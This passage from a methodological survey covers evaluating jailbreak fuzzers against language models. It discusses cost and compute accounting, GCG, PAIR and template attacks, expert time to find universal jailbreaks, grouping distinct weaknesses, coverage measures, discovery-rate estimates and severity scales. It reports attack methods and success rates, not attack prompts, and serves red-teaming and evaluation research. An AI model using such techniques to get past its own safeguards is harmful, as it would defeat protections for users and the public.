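Converting all these costs to dollars puts them on one scale, and FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* compares models this way. However, prices change, and a provider's price may not reflect what the computation costs. A tester who reports a dollar figure should also publish the token counts and the prices on the test date so that readers can recalculate the figure later.

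Set-up costs should be reported separately from the cost per goal. Suppose one fuzzer costs $500 to prepare and $1 per goal to run, while another needs no preparation but costs $6 per goal. The first is cheaper only for more than 100 goals, but leaving out the $500 would make it look six times cheaper for any number of goals. GPTFuzzer's set-up included 7,700 queries to find its five best seeds.

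The query total should also include failed attempts. Suppose a tool solves half of its goals after 10 queries each and uses its full allowance of 100 queries on each of the others without success. The average among solved goals is 10 queries, but the tool used 55 queries per goal overall, or 110 for every goal it solved. An attacker who cannot tell in advance which goals are solvable should expect to use 110 queries per solved goal.

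### Success against budget

A success rate at one budget is a single point on a curve that shows the share of goals solved within each budget. To draw the whole curve, the tester records how much effort the first success on each goal took. The curve never falls, because a goal solved within one budget still counts as solved at any larger budget.

Curves for two tools can cross. Suppose tool A has a 50% chance per query on 40% of the goals and no chance on the rest, while tool B has a 5% chance per query on every goal:

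| Queries per goal | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.92 |

Tool A is better with a budget of five queries, but B is better with 50. A also has an advantage for an attacker who has many possible goals and needs to achieve only a few of them quickly.

Other causes can produce the same pattern. A tool that needs a lot of set-up starts late but may then overtake a simpler one. An adaptive fuzzer may do badly until it finds its first working template, then improve quickly as it reuses the template on other goals.

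A tester can usually read the results for smaller query budgets from the log of one long campaign. But if the tool's behavior depends on its total budget, the tester has to run it again for each smaller budget. For example, a tool might explore at random for the first half of its budget and use its best templates in the second.

### Measuring compute

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, draw these curves with computation on the horizontal axis. They count floating-point operations, or FLOPs, the basic arithmetic steps that a computer performs. For a language model, the approximate number is

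FLOPs = 2 × number of parameters × number of tokens

An 8-billion-parameter model uses about 4 trillion FLOPs (4 TFLOPs) to process 250 tokens. Unlike running time, this figure does not depend on the hardware. The total includes the FLOPs used by the target, the judge and any model that helps write the prompts.

They tested ten open-weight models with three attacks: GCG, a set of fixed templates, and PAIR, in which another language model rewrites the prompt after each reply. Each attack had up to ten steps per goal. The table shows results for four of the models on 200 HarmBench goals. Each cell gives the average TFLOPs per goal needed to reach a 50% success rate, followed by the success rate after ten steps:

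| Target | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |
| Qwen3-4B | Not reached (36%) | 31.3 (98%) | 21.2 (86%) |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 189.0 (67%) | 44.8 (75%) | 24.5 (83%) |

SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with additional safety training. Under PAIR, it was less robust than the original at low budgets but more robust at higher ones. GCG broke SafeRL more easily than the original, perhaps because the safety training used prompts in ordinary language and GCG produces strings that look nothing like it.

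Results also varied by goal, which the overall averages don't show. The template attack needed about five times as much compute to reach 50% success on SafeRL for harassment as for cybercrime.

GCG's success rate fell from 99% on the smaller of the two Qwen2.5 models to 73% on the larger, which suggests that the larger model is more resistant. Ehghaghi and colleagues base their conclusion that larger models are more resistant on the compute needed to reach a 50% success rate, which rose 20-fold. This is weaker evidence, because the larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each GCG step takes much more compute even if the model is no harder to jailbreak.

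If the judge is included, a tester could greatly change an attack's apparent compute by choosing a different one. The judge in these tests had 8 billion parameters and read about 2,000 tokens per verdict, which the formula puts at 32 TFLOPs. This is eight times the compute for a 250-token reply from a target of the same size. An attacker who reads the replies personally would not need a judge. The published totals also seem too low for this formula, since several are smaller than the compute for a single verdict. They are safer to use as rough comparisons between attacks than as absolute measurements. Reporting compute separately for the target, the judge and the helper models would let readers leave out whatever does not apply to them.

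GCG and Generation Exploitation could also rank differently if they were matched by compute rather than by number of attempts. Generation Exploitation had far more chances to succeed, but it may have used much less compute. With the GCG settings in *Risk Under Pressure*, 500 steps would take roughly 67 times as much computation by the target as 392 replies of 250 tokens.

An attacker can also do most of the computation on a model other than the target. Ehghaghi and colleagues developed GCG strings on Qwen2.5 0.5B and used them on the larger Qwen3-8B, where the success rate reached 15% and then levelled off. Counting only the queries to Qwen3-8B would leave out nearly all of the computation behind this result.

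Compute-based measures suit open-weight models best, because the formula requires the number of parameters, which developers of leading commercial models seldom publish. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested no commercial services and no models larger than 8 billion parameters. They also note that FLOPs don't account for practical limits such as memory and latency.

### Expert time

AISI measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart, both tested on requests about biological misuse. The specialists took 10 minutes on the earlier system and more than seven hours on the later one, about 40 times as long. AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so recording only whether it succeeded would have shown no improvement.

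Part of the 40-fold difference arises because the 10-minute attack required an expert only to find and apply a publicly known weakness, while the seven-hour attack required an expert to invent a new jailbreak. Once someone publishes that jailbreak, the next attacker may need only minutes.

The time also varies within a single model. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes a model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse but only about 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Among recent models from different providers, the times ranged from about 30 minutes to five hours. A developer who quotes the time for the best-defended subject could mislead readers about the whole system.

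Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". It depends on who carries out the attack, and AISI expects a novice would take far longer than its specialists. The specialists also improve with practice, and Davies reports that they have developed more sophisticated attacks whenever defences have advanced. A rise from 10 minutes to seven hours may therefore understate how much safeguards have improved, and they may have improved even if the time has not changed.

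Jailbreaks took a similar amount of time to develop in later tests. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the final version, so the six-hour figure applies to the system before those updates.

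Tests of the next model, GPT-5.6, show that machine time and expert time are not interchangeable. OpenAI used more than 700,000 NVIDIA A100-equivalent GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. The best one succeeded on 10% of a set of cybersecurity tasks, and on none after OpenAI strengthened the safeguards. AISI's experts found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of their tests, often within hours.

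Unlike ordinary attackers, AISI could see the reasoning of the model that monitored conversations, the exact wording of the policy and the classifiers' verdicts as they came in. An outsider would probably have needed longer to find the same jailbreaks.

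## Counting distinct weaknesses and measuring how much was searched

A thousand successful prompts may all exploit one weakness. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, report that the model complied with 0.3% of direct harmful requests, but with up to 99.4% when they added the same short text to every attempt. A log of that test would contain a very large number of successes that all used the same trick. The 385 universal jailbreaks that Timm and colleagues found for Grok 4.5 could overlap in the same way, since a few of the techniques they combine may account for most of their success.

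A success rate therefore leaves out how many different weaknesses a fuzzer found and how many kinds of attack it tried.

### One fault, many crashes

Software testers have the same problem, because thousands of crashing files can all trigger one faulty line of code. Some fuzzers group crashes automatically. Stack hashing compares the lists of functions running at the time of each crash, while AFL compares which parts of the code ran for each file. Both methods miscount, since one bug can crash a program in several places and two bugs can crash it in the same place. Schloegel and colleagues endorse earlier advice against relying on either method when evaluating a fuzzer.

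A developer gets a much better answer by repairing one fault and rerunning all the crashing files. Those that no longer crash depended on that fault, and the rest have another cause.

A language model has no faulty line of code to repair, because its refusals depend on billions of weights acting together. Retraining changes many of those weights at once, so a prompt may stop working for reasons unrelated to the weakness the developer wanted to fix. An outside tester can't change a closed model and has to infer shared causes from the prompts and their effects.

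### Ways to group successful prompts

The easiest rule is to group prompts by wording, but a fuzzer that swaps synonyms can produce hundreds of differently worded prompts that mean the same thing. Comparing embeddings, the numerical representations of meaning that JBFuzz's judge also uses, is better at recognizing these as duplicates. *Dataset Featurization* (2025) uses a similarity threshold of 0.75 to decide whether two successful attacks are different. It then measures how often a method finds a given number of different attacks within a fixed number of attempts, so repeating one successful prompt doesn't improve a method's score.

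Any similarity threshold is somewhat arbitrary, and similarity doesn't sort prompts into clear groups. Prompt A may resemble B, and B may resemble C, while A and C are too different to match. The count is one or two, depending on how the program forms groups. The tester should also remove the goal from each prompt before comparing them, because otherwise a single template could count as two attacks after the fuzzer fills it with a fraud request and then a weapons request.

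Testers can also group prompts by attack technique. MLCommons (2026) published a taxonomy that classifies single-prompt attacks by how they manipulate the model and assigns each attack to exactly one category. This makes the labels repeatable, but fuzzers often blend templates. A prompt that combines role-play with disguised wording fits two categories, so labellers need a rule for which one takes priority. The attacker's technique also may not match the weakness in the model. For example, translation and encoding are different techniques, but both might work because the model's safety training was mostly in plain English.

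A third option is to compare the goals that each template solves. If two templates succeed on the same 30 goals out of 100 and fail on the rest, they may well exploit the same weakness. But trying 50 templates on 100 goals, ten times each, takes 50,000 queries, which is expensive. One attempt per goal would be cheaper but much noisier. If a template works half the time on every goal, two single-attempt runs of the template will agree on only about half the goals.

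Transfer to other targets gives further evidence. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) describes a public jailbreak, developed for the predecessor of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, that worked unchanged on the new model. It makes sense to count this as one old weakness that the upgrade didn't fix. Transfer between different companies' models is harder to interpret, because the filters around them may differ.

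Testing a mitigation is the closest equivalent to the software developer's fix. A developer can build a filter or retrain the model using half of the prompts in a group, then try the other half. If those prompts fail too, while prompts from other groups still work, the group probably shares a cause. The developer also needs harmless requests as a control. Goel and colleagues retrained Gemma 7B using all the successful prompts together, so their result doesn't show how many weaknesses those prompts represented.

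Even this method depends on the mitigation. A broad filter may stop two groups that a narrow one would separate.

### Eight prompts and five ways to count them

Here is an invented set of eight successful prompts. Prompts with the same letter in the second column have similar text, and each mitigation stops only the prompts listed beside it.

| Prompt | Wording | Technique | Goals solved | Works on a second target | Mitigation that stops it |
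|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Role-play | Fraud, hacking | Yes | X |
| 2 | A | Role-play | Fraud, hacking | Yes | X |
| 3 | B | Role-play | Fraud, hacking | Yes | X |
| 4 | C | Role-play | Fraud | No | Y |
| 5 | D | Translation | Fraud | No | Y |
| 6 | D | Translation | Fraud | No | Y |
| 7 | E | Encoding | Hacking | No | Y |
| 8 | F | Encoding | Fraud, hacking, weapons | Yes | Z |

The set contains six weaknesses if counted by wording, three by technique, four by goals solved, two by transfer and three by mitigation. Technique and mitigation both give three, but they group the prompts differently. Prompt 4 uses role-play, but the mitigation that stops it also stops both translation prompts and one of the encoding prompts.

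Grouping by mitigation is the most useful for a developer planning repairs. An outsider will usually have to group by wording, technique or goals, and should choose the rule before seeing the results because the choice can favour one tool over another. Under a wording rule, for example, a fuzzer that writes every template from scratch will score higher than one that replaces words with synonyms, even if both have found the same weaknesses.

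### Coverage inside the model

A count of weaknesses doesn't measure how much the fuzzer searched. Software testers measure this with code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of inputs has run. A test can expose a fault only in code that it runs, but running faulty code doesn't always trigger the fault. The guidelines that Schloegel and colleagues review therefore treat coverage as secondary to the number of real bugs.

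Researchers have looked for an equivalent in neural networks. These consist of many small units called neurons, each of which computes a number from the numbers it receives. In 2017 the developers of a tool called DeepXplore proposed neuron coverage:

neuron coverage = neurons whose output exceeds a threshold on at least one input / all neurons

Neuron coverage is only loosely analogous to code coverage. An input usually runs only some of a program's branches, but in most networks every neuron computes something for every input, so whether a neuron counts as "covered" depends on the threshold the tester sets. Later measures, such as DeepGauge's, are finer. According to *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), DeepGauge divides the range of values that each neuron produced during training into sections, then checks which sections the test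 inputs reach and whether any input pushes the neuron outside its range.

Two papers from 2019 already gave reasons to doubt these measures. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* cites experiments in which 25 random inputs reached almost 100% neuron coverage, and notes that testers can still find failures after that. *Boosting Operational DNN Testing Efficiency through Conditioning* gives a possible reason why finer measures may not help either: inputs that make a network fail are spread throughout the sections, so reaching a new section doesn't bring the tester closer to a failure.

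In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether coverage tracks failures in language models, including BERT, T5 and Llama-2. In the classification tests, they started with 5,000 texts that a model had labelled correctly. They then added either slightly altered versions that made the model fail or similarly altered versions that it still labelled correctly. On models of Llama-2's type, the failing texts raised one coverage measure, the share of neuron limits that inputs had crossed, by 22.1 percentage points, while the correctly labelled ones raised it by 21.6 points. Averaged over all the measures and model types, the failing texts raised coverage by only about 0.3 points more than the correctly labelled ones.

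Coverage rose with the diversity of the texts in 26 of 33 configurations, and with the range of categories they came from in 30. But using coverage to guide the search increased the number of failures found by less than 5%. Some of the simpler coverage measures also could not rise any further, because the original 5,000 texts had already activated every neuron in BERT at the lowest threshold.

NLC, one of the newer measures, has a more basic defect. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that it violates two principles of coverage, that adding a test should never lower the score and that the order of the tests should not matter. NLC measures how much the neurons' outputs vary, so adding texts similar to the existing ones can lower the score. On Llama-2, Ren and colleagues saw it fall from 0.180 to as little as 0.162 after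 they added the failing texts. A modified version that ignores such drops gave different scores when the order of the texts changed.

More favourable evidence comes from *Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (2024), which found clear differences in neuron coverage between ordinary prompts and jailbreak attempts. A classifier using neuron activity distinguished the two with 93.61% accuracy. This is useful for detecting attacks, but it doesn't show that a set of prompts with higher coverage will find more weaknesses. Black-box testers also can't use any of these measures, which require access to the model's internal activity.

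### Coverage from the outside

A black-box tester can measure only how varied the fuzzer's prompts were. The tester can list the kinds of harm, techniques and languages that matter and treat each combination as a cell in a grid. With 10 kinds of harm, 8 techniques and 5 languages, there are 400 cells, and a campaign that tried 100 of them has covered 25%. The tester can also embed all the prompts, divide the embedding space into regions and count the regions that contain at least one prompt.

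Both figures are easy to inflate. A single refused attempt is enough to mark a cell as covered, but it is weak evidence that the safeguards would hold against repeated attempts. A fuzzer can also reach new regions of meaning by drifting into irrelevant text. The tester should count a cell only after a minimum number of attempts that kept the goal intact. Even 100% coverage of the grid does not mean that the search was complete, because the grid contains only the techniques its designer already knew about.

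The studies of neuron coverage do not show whether these external measures predict the number of weaknesses found. Longer campaigns both visit more cells and find more weaknesses, so a test would have to compare campaigns with the same number of queries, a control like the one Ren and colleagues used.

### Estimating the chance of a new discovery

The log of a campaign also contains evidence about weaknesses the fuzzer has not yet found. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) uses a method from ecology to extract this evidence. An ecologist sampling insects in a rainforest catches some species many times and others only once. If many species have appeared only once, there are probably many more to find. In fuzzing, each input corresponds to a captured insect and each kind of program behaviour to a species.

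The Good-Turing estimate makes this exact:

chance that the next input shows a new kind ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of kinds that have appeared exactly once. The estimate works because, if the inputs are independent draws from the same source, each was equally likely to come last. The last input would have been a new discovery only if no other input showed the same kind, and f₁ of the n inputs meet that condition. The chance that the last input was a discovery is therefore about f₁/n, and the chance for the next input is almost the same.

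Böhme applied the formula to a week-long campaign in which AFL fuzzed an image-processing library, with different paths through the code as the species. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the chance of a new path was about 7 in a million per input. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 had appeared exactly once, and the chance had fallen to about 0.8 in a million. AFL's own display suggested the opposite, because the latest new path was 18 minutes old at 12 hours but only 31 seconds old at 24 hours. The time since the last discovery depends largely on luck, and the probability calculated from it swung by up to four orders of magnitude.

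A related formula, called Chao1, estimates the total number of kinds:

total ≈ kinds seen + ((n − 1) / n) × f₁² / (2 × f₂)

where f₂ is the number of kinds seen exactly twice.

Suppose a tester sends 2,000 independently generated prompts to a model and gets 60 harmful replies, which fall into 13 kinds of weakness. Three kinds account for 48 of the replies, two kinds appear twice each, and eight appear once each. The chance that the next prompt reveals a new kind is about 8/2,000, or 0.4%, so the tester should expect to send about 250 more prompts to find one. The Chao1 estimate of the total is 13 + 64/4 = 29 kinds, which would mean the campaign has found fewer than half of them.

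The estimated total is sensitive to small changes in the counts. If one of the eight single cases had turned up once more, it would be 21. Both estimates also depend on the judge and the grouping rule. If three of the eight single cases were false positives, the chance of a new kind would fall to 0.25%. If the tester grouped by exact wording and all 60 prompts were different, that chance would rise to 3%. Checking the single cases by hand is a good use of a reviewer's time.

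Adaptive search causes a more serious problem, because its inputs are not independent draws from a fixed source. A fuzzer that has found eight new kinds of weakness will mutate the templates that revealed them. Suppose it spends its next 500 queries doing this, and each kind appears again. No kind has then appeared exactly once, so the estimated chance of finding a new kind drops to zero, even though the fuzzer has explored nothing new.

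The estimates can also miss a sudden jump in coverage. Böhme used a similar method to predict how much of the image library's code AFL would cover. Ten minutes into the campaign, the method predicted 71.7% coverage at the 15-minute mark, but AFL reached 83.3%. Böhme attributes the jump to AFL's adaptive sampling. Most of the other forecasts were accurate to within one percentage point, and the errors tended to shrink as the number of inputs grew. But AFL generated tens of millions of inputs in half a day, while the campaigns against language models described earlier used at most tens of thousands of queries. Even with 63.6 million inputs, the Chao1 estimate of the total number of paths was about 6,370, which is 18% above the estimate of 5,408 at the end of the week.

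A tester can avoid much of this problem by setting aside part of the query budget for a random sample. For this part, the fuzzer's seeds and mutations stay fixed, and no result influences later prompts. The Good-Turing estimate is then sound for that way of generating prompts, but not for any other. As Böhme notes about AFL, the statistics cover only the inputs that the fuzzer can produce. If a fuzzer generates only English prompts, even a very low estimate gives no information about weaknesses in other languages.

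### Grading severity

A count of weaknesses gives the same weight to a prompt that produces mild insults and one that produces a working cyberattack. Testers therefore need a severity scale that developers accept. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, from experience at FAR.AI, that AI companies listen to researchers who disclose jailbreaks but dispute how severe the jailbreaks are.

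Software security has long had a common scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates flaws from 0 to 10. On June 30, 2026, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, Anthropic proposed a comparable framework for jailbreaks when it brought back Claude Fable 5. The draft covers only cybersecurity and has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical). Anthropic scores each jailbreak on four factors:

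- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different tasks or targets the technique works on.
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique.

The sum of the scores determines the level, except that a jailbreak that gives no capability gain gets level 0 whatever its other scores. Reviewers may raise the final level, for instance if the developer has no quick way to block the technique, but they may not lower it. The draft also lowers the score for capability gain if a jailbreak produces many answers and only an expert could pick out the correct ones.

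A jailbreak's severity grade can change over time. Anthropic gives the example of a model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before any other tool could find the flaw, a jailbreak that unlocked this ability would have been serious. Today every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the same behaviour would be graded level 0. A benchmark that reports severity therefore needs to give the date of each grade, or a model may seem to have become safer because public tools have improved.

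The Frontier Model Forum's proposal of November 2026, which Ferreira describes as CVSS-style, uses three factors that resemble the first three in Anthropic's draft. A scale from an industry body is more likely to be widely adopted than one company's draft. However, according to the Forum's *Publications* page, its members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Meta. These companies have an interest in how severe their own models' weaknesses appear, so independent graders would make the ratings more credible.

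Adding the levels together can understate serious weaknesses, because Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If model A has 20 weaknesses at level 1 and model B has one at level 4, A looks worse both by count (20 against 1) and by the sum of the levels (20 against 4). But if each level is five times as serious as the one below, B's one weakness outweighs all of A's by 125 to 20. Nobody has measured the true ratio, so reporting the number of weaknesses at each level is safer.

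### Two models with the same success rate

A map of weaknesses lists each distinct weakness, its severity, and the goals and techniques involved. It also shows which areas the search did not reach. Such a map can distinguish between models with the same success rate. Two models might both fail on 20% of goals, one because of a single weakness and the other because of a dozen unrelated ones. A single mitigation could bring the first model's failure rate close to zero, but the second model's developer would have to find and fix each weakness separately.

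Maps also make it easier to follow a model over time. If a developer keeps a few confirmed prompts for every weakness, rerunning them on each new version takes little effort and shows which weaknesses remain. Such a check would have caught the old jailbreak that still worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A falling attack success rate could hide such a case, because the developer may have fixed several common weaknesses but not a serious one.

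The map of a model's weaknesses depends on which kinds of attack the tester includes. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested closed models from leading developers with both single prompts and conversations of several turns. Combining the two kinds of test produced a different ranking of the models, and a different "failure map", from either kind alone. A fuzzer that sends only single prompts would miss the weaknesses that emerge over a conversation.

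## Comparing fuzzing tools fairly

Published results rarely show which language-model fuzzer is better, because each team chose its own targets, goals, budget and judge. Even within one study, the ranking of GPTFuzzer and TurboFuzzLLM reversed when the counting rule changed. Software fuzzing researchers had the same problem and spent years working out how to compare tools. Most of their methods also suit language models.

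### One pair of fuzzers, several winners

Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, examined 32 papers that proposed improvements to fuzzers and found problems in the experiments of every one. They then used more than 50,000 hours of processor time to show that such problems can change the result. Most of this went into comparing AFL with AFLFast, a modified version of it. They generally ran each fuzzer 30 times for 24 hours under each set of conditions. The table shows the median number of crashing inputs for nm, a small programming tool, and FFmpeg, which processes video:

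| Program and seeds | Time | AFL | AFLFast | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nm, empty file | 24 hours | 448 | 1,239 | Yes |
| nm, one valid file | 24 hours | 23 | 24 | No |
| nm, three sample files | 6 hours | 0 | 4 | Yes |
| nm, three sample files | 24 hours | 14 | 8 | Yes |
| FFmpeg, empty file | 24 hours | 382.5 | 369.5 | No |

AFLFast finds almost three times as many crashes as AFL in the first row, but this advantage disappears when the seed is a valid file, so reporting only the first row would mislead readers. The third and fourth rows come from the same runs, but AFLFast was ahead after six hours and AFL was ahead after 24 hours.

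Single runs can mislead even more. One AFL run on nm found just over 1,200 crashing inputs and one AFLFast run found about 800, although AFLFast had the higher median. Seventeen of the 32 papers did not give the number of runs, and Klees and colleagues assumed this meant one.

Crash counts also exaggerate the difference between the tools. Klees and colleagues traced the crashing inputs for a program called cxxfilt to their causes. AFL had classed 57,142 of these inputs as unique, but nearly all of them were caused by nine bugs. AFLFast's lead in crashes was very unlikely to be luck, with a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large between two equally good tools.) Its lead in bugs was small, with a p-value of 0.066.

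These results led to several recommendations. Researchers should compare a new fuzzer with a suitable baseline, such as the tool it modifies, on a representative range of programs. They should try several kinds of seeds, including an empty file, and document the seeds they use. They should run each fuzzer many times, for at least 24 hours each time, and plot its progress over time. The main measure should be the number of real bugs found, and researchers should use a statistical test to check whether the difference between fuzzers could be due to chance.

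### Shared platforms

Following this advice takes a lot of work and computing time. *FuzzBench* (Metzman, Szekeres and colleagues, 2021) describes a free Google service that does most of it. A developer writes about 100 lines of code to connect a fuzzer, and the service runs it against others on a standard set of real programs. The paper's main experiment covered 11 fuzzers and 22 programs, with 20 runs of about 23 hours for each combination, or 111,320 hours in total.

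FuzzBench gives every run one processor core and the same amount of memory, and its code fixes the version of each fuzzer and program. It mainly measures code coverage, using a tool that none of the fuzzers relies on. A fuzzer would have an advantage if its own measure decided the result. For the same reason, a language-model benchmark needs a scoring judge that none of the fuzzers uses.

AFL++, a successor to AFL, had the best average rank in the main experiment, but the top seven fuzzers did not differ significantly. When Metzman and colleagues repeated the experiment twice, fuzzers with similar scores switched ranks while the statistical groupings stayed the same. A ranking alone of the 11 fuzzers would therefore have suggested differences that the data did not support.

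Hazimeh, Herrera and Payer (2020) built *Magma*, a benchmark that compares fuzzers by counting bugs. They took 118 bugs that developers had fixed in seven widely used programs and put them back into recent versions by hand. Beside each bug they added a check that records whether a fuzzer *reaches* it, by running the faulty code, and whether the fuzzer *triggers* it, by also meeting the condition that causes the fault. A later step tests whether the fuzzer could *detect* the fault without the added check. In ten 24-hour runs on each program, seven fuzzers together reached 74 of the bugs and triggered 43.

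Magma uses real bugs because artificial ones had proved misleading. Klees and colleagues had still recommended LAVA-M, a set of four programs with 2,265 artificial bugs. These are all of one type, triggered when an input contains an exact value in the right place. Hazimeh and colleagues found that 94% of them were in one program, `who`. Adding them had enlarged the program so much that only 5.3% of its code did its original job.

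In that program, AFL++ triggered 819 bugs and honggfuzz triggered 750, while the other five fuzzers triggered one each. Both leaders had features for guessing exact values. On Magma's real bugs, AFL++ performed much like plain AFL on most of the programs. LAVA-M measured one narrow skill, and its huge number of bugs exaggerated the differences between fuzzers.

Magma and FuzzBench sometimes rank fuzzers differently. MOpt-AFL, a version of AFL, was one of the top two fuzzers in Magma but came seventh of 11 in FuzzBench. Metzman and colleagues suspect that settings explain part of the difference. In an earlier FuzzBench experiment, AFL did worse than MOpt-AFL but moved ahead once they switched on an option that skips AFL's slow, systematic first stage. Any comparison of fuzzers therefore depends on how each one is configured.

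### How papers applied the advice

Schloegel and colleagues reviewed 150 fuzzing papers published at leading conferences between 2018 and 2023. They found that 61% used no benchmark, 63% used no statistical test and 73% gave no measure of uncertainty. Half did not disclose their seeds. Klees and colleagues had published their recommendations before most of these papers appeared, but that was not enough to change practice.

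Schloegel and colleagues also tried to reproduce results from eight of the papers, including one on MemLock, a fuzzer that looks for inputs that exhaust a program's memory. In the original paper, MemLock found more "unique" crashes than AFL, and it did so again in the new runs. But when they traced the crashes on three programs to their causes, they found that AFL had triggered four bugs and MemLock three. MemLock treats deeper chains of function calls as progress, which may have made it produce many variants of the same crash.

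For one program, MemLock's developers had also lowered the limit on a type of memory without mentioning it in the paper. Without the lower limit, MemLock did not find the crashes reported for that program. An undisclosed system prompt that makes a language model easier to jailbreak would have much the same effect.

Schloegel and colleagues also found unequal seeds in the published files for PolyFuzz, a fuzzer for programs written in several languages. In one test, PolyFuzz had 58 seeds and its rival had 39. Before any fuzzing, PolyFuzz's seeds covered 814 connections between parts of the program, and its rival's covered 218. The developers replied that they had given all the fuzzers the same seeds in the original experiment but had not kept the files, so nobody can check this claim.

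The case most relevant to language models is DARWIN, which learns which mutations to use as it runs. Schloegel and colleagues replaced the learning with random choices, left the rest of the tool unchanged, and found no significant difference between the two versions. DARWIN may still be a good fuzzer, but the experiment gave no evidence that the learning helps. A similar test would suit language-model fuzzers that choose seeds with elaborate rules, as would a comparison with a baseline that only resends the request.

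### Significance and effect size

Most researchers who test for significance use the Mann-Whitney test, which considers only the order of the results. It ranks the runs of both tools together from worst to best. If the tools are equally good, every way of assigning these ranks to the two tools' runs is equally likely. The p-value is the share of these assignments that separate the tools at least as strongly as the observed one. By convention, a difference is significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

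Schloegel and colleagues give an example with three runs per tool, in which one fuzzer scores 1,000, 1,001 and 1,002 for coverage and the other scores 1,205, 1,207 and 1,208. Luck is a very poor explanation for this gap, but the test cannot rule it out at the usual 0.05 threshold. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six ranks belong to the first fuzzer. Two of them separate the fuzzers completely, one with each fuzzer on top, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value, which counts a win for either tool, is 2/20, or 0.10. With four runs per tool, there are 70 arrangements, and the smallest p-value is 2/70, or about 0.03.

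They recommend at least ten runs and prefer permutation or bootstrap tests to Mann-Whitney. A permutation test on the difference in averages accounts for the size of the gaps, but three runs per tool still allow only 20 arrangements, which limits how small the p-value can be. A bootstrap test resamples the measured results and can produce a smaller p-value, but only by assuming that three runs represent the tool's full range of behavior.

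In *My Fuzzer Beats Them All!*, Paaßen, Surminski and colleagues (2021) measured how much the number of runs matters when comparing fuzzers. They tested AFL and seven variants of it on up to 42 programs, each with one known bug. After ten runs per program, AFL and the variant FairFuzz were clearly ahead of another variant, AFLFast, but after 30 runs the three were tied. Paaßen and colleagues advise researchers with little computing time to make more runs rather than longer ones.

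A p-value doesn't measure how much better a tool is, since with enough runs even a trivial difference becomes significant. Researchers therefore also report an effect size. A common one is the Vargha-Delaney measure:

A₁₂ = (pairs of runs in which tool A scores higher + half the ties) / all pairs of runs

The A₁₂ statistic estimates the chance that a random run of tool A beats a random run of tool B. If the tools are equally good, it is 0.5. Suppose four runs of A solve 60, 62, 65 and 70 goals, and four runs of B solve 58, 61, 63 and 64. A scores higher in 11 of the 16 pairs, so A₁₂ is 0.69, but the Mann-Whitney p-value is 0.49. A did better in these runs, but the results are also quite compatible with no difference between the tools.

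A₁₂ is 1 whenever every run of tool A solves more goals than every run of tool B, whether the gap is one goal or fifty, so readers choosing a tool also need the difference in goals solved.

Some results have only two possible values, such as whether a campaign found a universal jailbreak. Paaßen and colleagues use Fisher's exact test for these, with the odds ratio as the effect size. If tool A finds a universal jailbreak in 8 of 10 campaigns and tool B in 2 of 10, the odds are 8/2 = 4 for A and 2/8 = 0.25 for B. The odds ratio is 4 / 0.25 = 16, and the p-value is about 0.02.

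Testing many pairs of tools also produces false positives. FuzzBench's 11 fuzzers form 55 pairs, which makes 1,210 comparisons on 22 programs. If all the fuzzers were equally good, about 60 of these would still be significant at the 5% level. Schloegel and colleagues recommend first testing whether the tools differ at all, and only then comparing pairs, with a stricter threshold. FuzzBench also tests each fuzzer's average rank across all the programs.

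### A crossed design for language models

In a crossed design, every tool attacks every target under the same conditions. For language-model fuzzers, this means the same goals, initial seeds, and query budget. The same judge should score all final results, and no tool should use that judge to guide its search. The tester must also count successes the same way for every tool. For instance, each tool could submit one final prompt per goal, which the tester sends to the target once more for scoring.

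Tools that use a language model to rewrite prompts should all be compared using the same model. Otherwise, a tool might score higher only because its model writes better. Paaßen and colleagues restricted their tests to AFL and its variants for a similar reason. When two fuzzers share most of their code, a researcher can trace a difference in results to the few parts that differ.

Each fuzzer's budget has to include preparation. Of the 150 papers that Schloegel and colleagues reviewed, eight gave the fuzzers unequal computing resources, and in four of those the new fuzzer had extra time to analyse the program or prepare its seeds. A language-model fuzzer has the same advantage if it queries the target to select good seeds before the official start.

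The tester should also run the tools side by side. If tool A attacks a hosted model in March and tool B attacks it in April, an update in between could change which tool does better. The tester can avoid this by starting campaigns in pairs, one for each tool, so that any change in the model affects both.

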